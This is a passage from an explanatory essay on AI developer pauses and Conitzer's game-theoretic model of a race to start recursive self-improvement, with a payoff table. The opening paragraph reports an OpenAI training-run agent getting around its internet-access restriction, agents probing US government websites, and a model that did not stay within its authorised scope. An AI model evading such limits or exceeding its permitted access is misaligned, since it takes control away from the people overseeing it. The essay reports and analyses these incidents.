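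Problems remained after these pauses. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company stopped that run and announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

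So companies could still stop their systems, and they did so even when it delayed a product. They were less able to correct them, since a similar failure happened within weeks of the first pause. A pause gives engineers time to look for a repair, but competition may push them to start again before they find one.

Conitzer uses a simple game to examine that pressure. Two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A developer who starts gains a benefit of 1, and each process started causes expected damage *r* to both developers. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*. If only one does, that developer gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. Conitzer then assumes instead that a second process adds no damage, perhaps because such processes either always end in disaster or never do. In that case, each developer gets 1 − *r* when both start.

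| Damage from one process | If the damage adds up | If a second process adds none |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Both start and both lose | Both start and both gain |
| More than 1 | Neither starts | Both start and lose, or neither starts |

When the damage adds up and lies between 0.5 and 1, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by starting, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. Many people describe the AI race this way, but those who think the damage would far exceed the benefit are describing the bottom row, where starting alone makes no sense. If a second process adds no damage, a developer who would never start alone may still start because the rival already has. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and live in a house that might be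 extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too.

He thinks developers could drift into that position because they are used to pushing ahead with less dangerous systems, like neighbours who have always lit small candles and now find only large ones for sale. If the bottom right-hand corner of the table is accurate, each developer would be glad to hold back as long as the other did, so neither has to make a sacrifice. They mainly need a reliable way to see what the other is doing. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work without a binding agreement, but the pauses lasted only a few weeks, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do if holding back meant losing its lead.

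Such an agreement would also have to specify what counts as starting. Conitzer admits that his game treats starting recursive self-improvement as pressing a button. In practice, people may hand over the work gradually, with no moment of decision unless they draw a clear line beforehand.
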